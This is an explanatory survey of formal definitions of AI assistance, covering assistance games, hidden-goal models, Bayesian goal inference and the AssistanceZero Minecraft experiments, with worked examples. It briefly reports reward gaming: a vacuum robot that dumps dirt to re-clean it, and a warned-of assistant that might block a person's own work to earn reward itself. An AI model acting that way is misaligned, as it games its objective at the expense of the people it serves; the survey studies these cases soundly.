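# Formal definitions of AI assistance: inferred goals, preferences, empowerment and attainable utility

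## What a formal definition of assistance has to specify

A formal definition of assistance states mathematically what it means for one agent to help another. Researchers in robotics and machine learning write such definitions for household robots, coding tools and chatbots because a machine needs a quantity to compute, and the instruction "be helpful" does not specify one. Every definition involves a person, who wants something, and an assistant, the AI system that acts to help. But the assistant usually has to act before it knows what the person wants.

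If designers knew a person's objective, the rest would be fairly ordinary engineering. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that they could train the assistant directly on that objective. But designers rarely know it, because people pursue their goals poorly, don't know what their goals are, or change them.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) measures how much less an assistant helps when it doesn't know the user's goal. In a small computer game, twelve graduate students crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch items such as wood, food or gold, and every move to a new square required an open door. The assistant could open one door before each move. Opening doors at random would have saved the students 25% of their actions. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78% (the student always had to open the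 first door, so 100% was impossible). Two assistants that had to guess the goal from the students' moves saved 51% and 55%. The game was an easy setting for guessing, because opening a wrong door carried no penalty.

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, name three strategies for an unsure assistant: ask, help with the most likely goals, or do something that helps with many goals at once. *Vision* (2026) adds making a suggestion without carrying it out, watching a little longer, picking a reversible action and staying silent. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) instead classifies situations by whether the robot knows both the goal and how the person will act, only the goal, or neither. These approaches are sensible, but none determines which response is right in a given case, so the assistant also needs a way to score its options.

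### The vocabulary of decisions

Nearly all the definitions use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies step-by-step decisions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In the door game, it consists of the student's square and the open door, if any, which makes 49 × 5 = 245 states. *Actions* are what each party can do. The student has nine (open a door in any of four directions, move in any of four directions, or pick something up), and the assistant has five (open one of four doors, or do nothing). A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "when the food lies to the north, open the north door nine times out of ten". A *reward function* scores states and actions; in the door game, it subtracts 1 whenever the student has to open a door. The sum of these scores over time is the *return*.

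Most definitions also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

Two functions then measure how good a situation is. In the notation of *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards. If someone stands one step west of an exit worth 1 and their policy is to walk east, V is 1. If they first step west by mistake, they need two more steps to get out, so Q for "west" is 0.9² = 0.81, which is 0.19 less than V.

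A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action), a reward function and a discount factor (*Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2012). The decision-maker in an MDP sees the state. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, and the decision-maker gets only observations that depend on it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra applied techniques from operations research to such problems in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1996).

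The standard example is the tiger problem, which Sutton and Barto describe in *Reinforcement Learning*. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and a big reward is behind the other. For a small penalty, the agent can listen, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

The agent maintains a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden possibilities, and updates it after each observation using *Bayes' rule*. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Starting from 50–50, one sound from the left raises the probability of "tiger on the left" to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the probability would have returned to 0.5.

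A belief also turns uncertain rewards into a single number. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) defines the reward of an action under a belief as the probability-weighted average of its rewards in the possible states. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the tiger carries a penalty of 100. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds it is about +6.7, so a second listen can be worth its penalty, without a special rule that favours listening. The POMDP has become an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and information has value in it because better beliefs lead to better choices.

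Fern and Tadepalli model the assistant's problem as a collection of MDPs, one for each possible goal. The assistant is in one of them but can't see which. The person's actions give it evidence about their goal, just as the sounds gave evidence about where the tiger was.

The last two concepts come from information theory. *Entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain a distribution is, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. Fern and Tadepalli consider a competent person who always accepts a useful offer of help and can ignore a useless one without penalty. They prove that the average number of wrong offers a simple assistant makes to this person is at most the entropy of the goals, so with four equally likely goals the average is at most two.

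The *mutual information* between two variables is the entropy of one minus the entropy that remains once the other is known: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). The tiger's position has an entropy of 1 bit before listening and 0.61 bits after one sound, so one sound carries 0.39 bits of information about the position. If a person sets a lamp's switch to on or off at random, the mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 1 bit when the switch works, because the setting determines the lamp's state, and 0 when the wire is cut.

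The mutual information between a person's actions and their goal measures how much the assistant can learn about that goal by watching, whereas the mutual information between the person's actions and the states that follow measures how much control the person has.

### A corridor with four rooms

One small example will serve for every definition. It is an illustration made for this text, simple enough to check by hand.

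A person stands in a corridor and cannot open doors. They want to be in one of four rooms, numbered 1 to 4. Reaching that room is worth 1 to them, and reaching any other is worth nothing. One door leads to room 1 and another leads to rooms 2, 3 and 4; both are shut. The assistant does not know which room the person wants, and it can do one of five things:

- OPEN ONE: open the door to room 1.
- OPEN THREE: open the door that leads to rooms 2, 3 and 4.
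- CARRY: put the person in room 1 and shut the door.
- ASK: find out which room the person wants, at a cost of 0.2, then open the right door.
- NOTHING: leave everything as it is.

The probability of each room is unspecified. A definition that uses a belief about these probabilities must include one, but some definitions need none. OPEN ONE and CARRY serve the same room. After OPEN ONE the person walks by themselves, whereas after CARRY they are stuck because they cannot open the door again.

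A precedent besides the door game is a toy scene in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020). A robot operates several doors for a person who wants to get to place C, but it wrongly infers that they want to get to B. Opening every door would be no better than opening two, because one of the others is too small for the person and the last leads to C anyway.

### Four choices behind every definition

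To pick among the five actions, a definition must specify what the assistant is increasing, how it assumes the person acts, which goals it counts as possible, and who does the work.

**A definition has to specify what the assistant increases.** *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a poor choice, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The paper also warns that a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Its definition therefore makes the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, the assistant's fixed objective. Du and colleagues instead increase the person's ability to affect their surroundings. In the corridor, the first objective scores the five actions by how well they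 get the person into the room they want, and the second by how much the person can bring about afterwards.

**How the person acts.** An assistant that learns from behaviour needs a *human model*, an assumption about how the person acts given what they want. Suppose the person is equally likely to want each of the four rooms, and steps towards the door of room 1. If people who want room 1 do this nine times in ten and everyone else does so one time in ten, Bayes' rule raises the probability of room 1 from 0.25 to 0.75. If people wander in corridors regardless of which room they want, the same step leaves it at 0.25. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that how a belief changes depends on the person's entire policy, because only the policy determines how likely the observed action was under each goal.

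The usual assumption is that people choose nearly optimally, with some noise, and that their preferences don't change. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) calls this assumption fundamental to a range of approaches. The most common model of the noise is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, and a number β sets how strongly the person favors better actions. Other models give more weight to people's limitations. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant maintains a belief about the person's cognitive limits and current state of mind so that it can predict how they will react to help.

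Even an assistant that never guesses at goals needs some of this to be specified. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but their formulas still contain parameters for how rational people are, how often they act from habit and what they expect of each other. Even the sparse model in Du and colleagues' grid experiments assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring square.

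A formal definition has to specify **which goals are possible**. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the likelihood of the person's actions, so a goal that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the person does. An assistant that considers only rooms 1 to 4 can never infer that someone would rather stay in the corridor.

How much it hurts to leave the person's goal out of the assistant's candidates depends on what happens when the assistant guesses wrong. Fern and colleagues simulated an assistant that suggests folders to someone opening or saving a file. The user needed 1.34 clicks on average when the assistant could suggest only folders the user had visited before and the folders above them, and 1.23 when it could suggest any of the 226 folders. The difference is small, as one would expect, because a bad suggestion is easy to ignore. In a grid experiment by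 Du and colleagues, the assistant moved heavy blocks for a simulated person trapped in the middle, and considered two possible goals. The person reached the goal in every trial when it was one of those two, but in only 55% of trials when it was not. The assistant could put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person then waited beside it, giving the assistant no further evidence about the goal.

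One remedy is a larger set of goals, but this makes the computation harder. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, report that earlier work of this kind used fewer than 20 possible goals, while their own test has more than 10^400. In that test, the assistant helps to build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. Heitzig and Potham instead let a goal be any of a wide collection of sets of states, such as "one of the states in which I am indoors by noon", and do not try to identify which one the person has.

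**Who does the work.** Du and colleagues describe a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. Which is better depends on the context, and someone with a broken leg may well prefer to be carried. Many reward functions do not distinguish between the two kinds of help. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft test, a correct block adds 1 to the shared reward whoever places it, so they count the human's actions separately to measure how much labour the assistant saved. A designer can also settle the matter by limiting the assistant's actions. In Fern and colleagues' cooking game, the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them, because no one can take a poured ingredient back out of the bowl. The hallway robot can both clear (OPEN ONE) and carry (CARRY), so any distinction between them has to come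 from the definition of assistance itself.

### Two families

Most existing definitions fall into two families. In the older one, the assistant infers the person's goal or preferences and acts on them. Its central model is the *assistance game*, in which both the person and the assistant receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the *reward parameters* θ, which determine the reward function. The assistant represents its uncertainty about the goal as a belief over θ and treats the person's actions as evidence about θ.

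Under the other family of definitions, the assistant increases what the person can do instead of pursuing the person's actual goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares this to a good parent, who equips a child to make their own choices without prescribing the outcome. Definitions in which the assistant forms no belief about which goal the person has are *goal-agnostic*. In these definitions, ability can be measured by *empowerment*, which is the greatest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the states that follow. It can also be measured by *attainable utility*, which is the expected return an agent could get by pursuing a given goal, taken over many goals, or by the number of goals the person can reach.

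The families overlap. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the assistant plays an assistance game, a model from the first family, but learns the true reward function only after a delay. The objective that solves this game trades off expected reward against the ability to do well under a range of reward functions later, which is a measure from the second family.

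## Assistance games: a shared reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. A game consists of:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions for the person, A^H, and another for the assistant, A^R;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which depend on both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ);
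- a prior P₀(s, θ) over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from the prior. Only the person sees θ, which stays the same for the rest of the game. At every step both see the state and choose an action, and then each sees what the other did. Both policies can use the whole history of states and actions, but only the person's can also use θ. The history doesn't include rewards. If the assistant could see its reward after each step, it could often work out θ without paying any attention to the person.

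Both players try to maximise the joint return

J(π^H, π^R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ) ],

where the expectation averages over the prior, the transitions and any randomness in the policies. For a fixed policy π^H of the person, a *best response* is an assistant policy that makes J as large as possible. The formula contains no bonus for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach, and the assistant to learn, only because both earn more when the assistant knows θ.

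In the corridor, θ is the number of the room the person wants. Let p be the assistant's probability for room 1, and ignore discounting. OPEN ONE and CARRY each have an expected return of p, OPEN THREE has 1 − p, ASK has 0.8 and NOTHING has 0. So the assistant should choose OPEN THREE when p is below 0.2 and ASK when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, OPEN ONE and CARRY tie for the highest expected return.

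### From hidden goals to a second player

The idea predates the term "assistance game". In a 2007 conference paper, Fern and colleagues described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state was the person's goal. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the *hidden-goal MDP* in 2010, and Fern and colleagues developed it in detail in 2014. The model has states, a finite set of goals, two sets of actions, transitions, rewards, and starting distributions for the state and the goal. The person and the assistant take turns, and all rewards are from the person's point of view.

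Unlike CIRL, it also includes the person's policy. Fern and colleagues treat this policy as an input that gives the probability of each of the person's actions for every state and goal. The policy doesn't have to be a good one. In practice the designer doesn't have it, so they estimate it from the person's behaviour, starting from the assumption that people are close to rational.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a hidden-goal MDP is a special case of their game, CIRL, with θ encoding the goal. The hidden-goal MDP treats the person as part of the environment, whereas in CIRL the person is a player who can notice that the assistant is watching and choose actions partly for what they reveal.

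### Two reductions to a POMDP

The general problem of planning for two players with private information, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a table that lists an action for every possible θ. The person looks up their own θ and acts. The coordinator sees the action and lowers the probability of every θ for which the table listed a different action. This is a POMDP with a single decision-maker and |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and solving it gives the best possible pair of policies. It is hard to solve because the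 number of possible tables is |A^H| to the power |Θ|. In the corridor, where the person can step towards either door, there are 2⁴ = 16 tables. With twenty rooms there would be more than a million.

Using a coordinator also means assuming that someone can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible with a real person, but they think the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

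The other reduction leaves the person as they are. It fixes π^H, as Fern and colleagues did, and looks for the assistant's best response. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general result to Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*: finding a best response to a fixed human policy is the same as solving a single-agent POMDP. The hidden part is θ, and the person's actions are the observations. When the person takes action a^H in state s, the assistant updates its belief by

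b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π^H(a^H | s, θ).

The assistant now chooses only among its own actions, so the million tables are no longer needed. But the answer is only as good as the human model that supplies π^H (a separate section covers the choice of this likelihood). *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* simulated people who were still learning which options they liked. For most of them, an assistant with the correct model of that learning reduced the reward they lost, but one that modeled them as noisy experts could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

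The problem is still hard when the person's behavior is fixed. Fern and colleagues prove that planning in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The person secretly picks one of its clauses as their goal, and the two players take turns setting the formula's variables, with the person choosing each value by coin toss. Both win if the secret clause comes out true. The assistant learns nothing about the goal until the end, when it's too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, and I think someone fetching firewood, for example, would reveal more about their goal.

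### What the person's policy has to depend on

The two best-known accounts of these games differ on what a person needs to know to act optimally. Laidlaw and colleagues write that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ, citing the CIRL paper. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person's policy also depends on the assistant's belief.

The CIRL paper supports the second version. Its corollary is that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, except that the person also uses θ to pick their entry from the coordinator's table. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later compute the person's best response, they again make the assistant's belief part of the state.

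A small example shows that the belief can matter. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, A and B, and two rounds. In each round the person may wave, which lowers the reward by 0.1, and then the assistant picks an action that earns 1 if it fits the goal. The best plan is to wave in the first round if the goal is A, keep still if it is B, and never wave again. Its expected return is 2 − 0.05 = 1.95. If the state looks the same in both rounds, a person whose policy uses only the state and the goal can't tell that the assistant already knows the goal, and has to wave twice or risk not waving at all. Their best expected return is 1.90.

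This doesn't undermine the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, because it computes a best response to a fixed human model that doesn't have to be optimal. They also found that models with a memory of past events predicted real players better than models that used only the current state.

### Why a good teacher gives up some reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. This is a reasonable way to learn from a person who acts as if alone. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a person can be a worse partner than one who teaches, and they give an example simple enough to work through by hand.

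The person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. First the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. The assistant sees two staples and infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It will get no more evidence, so its best policy is to act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person made one of each instead, the assistant would infer θ = 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would give up 0.02 on their own items and gain 4.1 on the assistant's. In the optimal solution, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55) makes one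 of each.

Averaged over all values of θ, the expected return rises from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because most people in the example have clear preferences, and the assistant can already learn what it needs by seeing them act on those preferences.

The paper's experiment tests a richer case. A demonstrator steers a robot around a grid in which some areas are more rewarding than others, then the robot starts from a random square and acts on whatever reward function it has inferred. The expert demonstrator heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive demonstrator chooses the path τ that maximises

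φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) counts the features of the squares along the path, φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with parameters θ, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about being understood. In the paper's illustration this path visits both rewarding areas.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two on 500 random reward functions, with 3 features and again with 10. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate. They worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best path. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how many people teach this way.

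Shah and colleagues compare assistance games with *reward learning*, in which a system estimates a reward function from human feedback and then optimises the estimate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) summarises Shah and colleagues' result as showing that an assistant in the game can satisfy people's preferences better than a traditional reward learning system.

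The corridor shows where such an advantage can come from. Suppose a gate blocks the way to both doors. An assistant that learns and acts with a single policy can open the gate at once, see which way the person walks, and then choose a door. It also doesn't need to find out whether the person wants room 2 or room 3, because the same door leads to both. A system that has to finish learning before it acts can't open the gate early, and may ask about a difference that doesn't matter. Given the same human model and the same opportunities to act and observe, the assistant could also choose to learn first and act later, so an exact solution of the game can't do worse than that approach, but exact solutions are hard to compute.

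### Solving large games

*Human-AI Collaboration* calls assistance games "extremely intractable to solve" because deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn preferences and coordinate with a partner at the same time. It recommends working on the parts separately, for instance by studying coordination when the assistant already knows the reward. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* similarly recalls that simulating a human was fairly easy and that the hard part was finding the robot's optimal policy.

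A common shortcut, Q_MDP, assumes that the assistant will learn θ right after its next action. It computes the value of each action for every possible goal and picks the action with the best average. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares Q_MDP with an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and pursues it. In puzzles with doors, keys and gems, the fastest plan for the most likely goal sometimes made another goal unreachable. Q_MDP kept both likely goals reachable, while the random draw was less safe. In one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, however, Q_MDP failed, and the random draw sometimes helped by luck. Q_MDP also never gives up reward to learn θ, because it assumes that θ will be known after the next action anyway.

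Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger game, set in Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. θ is the finished house. The reward for each step is the reduction in edit distance, which is the fewest blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the current grid into the house, so placing an incorrect block gives a reward of −1. The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, with little idea of the design, but it needs specific knowledge to add decorations.

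Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. The assistant trained with a fixed human model and learned to build almost nothing. They attribute this to noise in the reward. The score depends on the person's moves as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong and loses a point. Early in training, the assistant mainly learns that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so it stops doing it.

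Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that simulates many possible continuations before each move. Tree search needs to know what happens after each move and how much reward it earns. In chess the rules supply this, but in an assistance game both depend on θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with four outputs:

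- a policy, which proposes actions for the assistant;
- a value, which estimates the return from the current history onwards;
- a prediction of θ, in the form of probabilities for the block types at each location;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

The third output makes 10^400 possible houses manageable because the network outputs 1,100 small distributions instead of one enormous one. At each step, the search uses the predictions to simulate the person's replies and estimate rewards, then picks an action. After each batch of episodes, training moves the policy towards the choices the search made, the value towards the returns that followed, and the two predictions towards the actual houses and human actions. The θ prediction tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

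They tested each assistant with a simulated builder on houses it hadn't seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the tree search after training made no real difference (80.2% and 158 actions). The search evidently helped during training, and the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

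### From simulated builders to real ones

A best response to an inaccurate model of a person may not help a real person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recorded episodes in which five people built houses, half the time with an experienced player as their assistant. Two of the models pursued only the reward. They predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did, finishing at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Models trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions best, but small errors accumulated, and the best predictor finished only 41% in ten minutes. piKL combines the two approaches, using a tree search that favours both high reward and humanlike moves. Trained on all the recordings, it predicted actions nearly as well as pure imitation and finished 75%.

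With this piKL model as the builder, AssistanceZero cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant the way many language models are trained, first to predict what people do and then by fine-tuning on examples of an expert helping. This assistant saved about four actions, but the comparison is a bit unfair because the expert examples came from only about nine episodes.

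In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by its response to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the rest.

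This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable when the rewards are clear and a simulator is available, but weaker evidence about chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version in which chat messages are the actions, one language model plays a person with a task, and another judges whether the assistant completed it. Because the judge has the task description, the assistant would get no reward for misleading the simulated person. They have not built it, and their Minecraft comparison left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers.

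### When one exchange is enough

AssistanceZero learns from the builder's actions but doesn't assume that the builder is trying to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* models a person who teaches, as CIRL does, and finds games in which a single action is enough to identify the person's goal. The assistant sees that action before it responds.

In the paper's example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the assistant each add one. Shape X needs both new blocks at the side. Shape Y needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

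Suppose the person wants X, but the assistant gives X a probability of 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. An assistant that models the person as acting alone expects someone who wants X to do this every time and someone who wants Y to do it half the time. Its probability for X rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, so it still considers Y more likely and puts its block on top. Starting with a block on top wouldn't have helped the person either, since that block is wrong for X. Whenever the initial probability of X is below 1/3, nothing the person can do will get X built, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't change this.

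The remedy is to imagine a short chain of players. The first person acts alone. The first assistant interprets them literally and responds with some noise. The second person anticipates this response, so if they want Y, they do better to start on top, which rules out X and makes the right response more likely. With modest noise, the expected reward is 1.76 for starting on top and 1.32 for starting at the side. The second assistant, which is the one that actually acts, expects the person to reason this way. It takes a block at the side as a sign of X and a block on top as a sign of Y, and it approaches certainty as the person approaches perfect rationality.

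The paper proves that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game when every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. It calls such games *action-separable*. Checking for the property and computing the solution takes very little computation, with running time proportional to |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|.

The conditions are strict enough to exclude the corridor game when the person can only step towards one door or the other. The person then has two signals for four rooms, so the game doesn't meet the conditions, even though the assistant only needs to know which door to open. Redefining the goals as "room 1" and "any other room" would fix this case, but a designer has to notice the problem first.

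A more serious worry is that the person may not be trying to teach the assistant. Someone who wants Y but starts at the side, because the order makes no difference to them, will get X. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges that earlier work raised similar doubts, and replies that people have more control over the outcome when the assistant infers more from their actions, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That holds for someone who knows the code, since they can get either shape from any starting belief. But the paper validates the method with calculations on the block example, so how quickly people would learn the code remains untested.

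### Learning a code from scratch

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how the two parties could develop such a code without agreeing on it first. Their game lasts T rounds, and each round has its own θ, set before play begins. The person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then see a shared reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the CIRL assistant, this assistant can learn from its rewards. At the start, the person's actions have no meaning to the assistant, and every action that might establish a meaning also affects the reward.

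The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy maps θ to the person's actions, and the other maps those actions to the assistant's responses. *Assistance regret* is the benchmark's total reward minus the total reward the person and the assistant actually earned. With 20 possible values of θ and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 10^30 pairs, which is too many to try them all.

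Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get around this by accepting a fraction of the benchmark, 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The assistant's rule is in effect a menu with one response for each signal, and the person picks the best response for the current θ. Adding a response helps less when the menu is already long, and known algorithms use this diminishing return to find a menu at least about 63% as good as the best one. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction with comparable regret unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

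The total shortfall, measured against that 63%, grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. That is an average of 0.1 per round, and the average keeps shrinking with more rounds. If the two parties start with a shared scheme for translating sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the total grows only as √T, which would average 0.01 per round over the same 10,000 rounds.

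The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms, but the person must run an algorithm that works out a good joint plan from all past values of θ, then play the human half of that plan, changing it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. A second computer program could plausibly do this, but it is demanding for a person, so the theorems are best read as showing what a cooperative pair could achieve.

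### Help that the shared reward cannot tell apart

All these methods maximise the joint return, so none of them breaks the tie between OPEN ONE and CARRY. A better belief about θ doesn't break it either, because it raises or lowers both scores equally.

A designer can break the tie by changing the reward, and which action then scores higher depends on the change. If each step the person takes lowers the reward slightly, as opening a door did in Fern and colleagues' game, CARRY scores higher. If θ can also describe later wishes, such as "room 1 now, room 3 afterwards", OPEN ONE scores higher, because a person shut in room 1 can't leave.

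Rewarding the assistant only for its own work is riskier. In one of their PPO variants, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which made it build slightly more. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

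## Inferring the goal from what the person does and says

In an assistance game, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to learn about the person's goal from their behaviour. Its belief before an observation is the *prior*, and its belief afterward is the *posterior*. The human model supplies the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed action if a given goal were the true one.

In the corridor, suppose the door to room 1 is on the left, the other door is on the right, and the person is equally likely to want any of the four rooms. Someone who wants room 1 steps left with probability 7/8, and anyone else does so with probability 1/8. If the person steps left, room 1 has a weight of 1/4 × 7/8 = 7/32, and each other room has a weight of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 10/32, gives a posterior probability of 0.7 for room 1 and 0.1 for each other room.

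Before the step, OPEN THREE scored 0.75 and OPEN ONE scored 0.25. After it, OPEN ONE scores 0.7 and OPEN THREE scores 0.3. ASK still scores higher than both, at 0.8, but a second step left would raise the probability of room 1 to 49/52, or about 0.94, and OPEN ONE would then be better than ASK.

### Where the likelihoods come from

*Inverse planning* calculates the 7/8, which a designer could also estimate by watching many people in corridors. For each candidate goal, the assistant works out how someone pursuing that goal would act, then checks how well this predicts what the person did. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to reward functions. It usually uses a set of expert demonstrations, whereas an assistant may have only the few actions the person has taken so far.

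The earliest algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Most later work uses the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)).

Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a to someone with goal g. With only two actions, the probability of choosing each depends only on β times the difference between their values. If a step in the wrong direction is worth 0.19 less than a step in the right one, as it was for the person walking to an exit in the earlier example, a β of about 10 gives the 7/8. A β of 5 would make the posterior for room 1 only 0.46, and a β of 20 would make it 0.94. If β is 0, the step gives no information about the goal. If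 β is infinite, a single step rules out every goal it doesn't serve, so one mistake would permanently rule out the true goal.

### Comparisons, corrections and instructions as choices

People also reveal what they want by talking, pushing a robot's arm away or switching the machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as evidence of the same kind. Whatever the person does, they chose it from a set of options C, and each option c stands for some behaviour of the robot, ψ(c). A reward function r scores that behaviour, and the likelihood is again Boltzmann:

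P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(ψ(c′))).

When an option stands for several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the options and what each one stands for.

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
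| Switches the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | Staying put from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any route that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Punishes the robot | Reward or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

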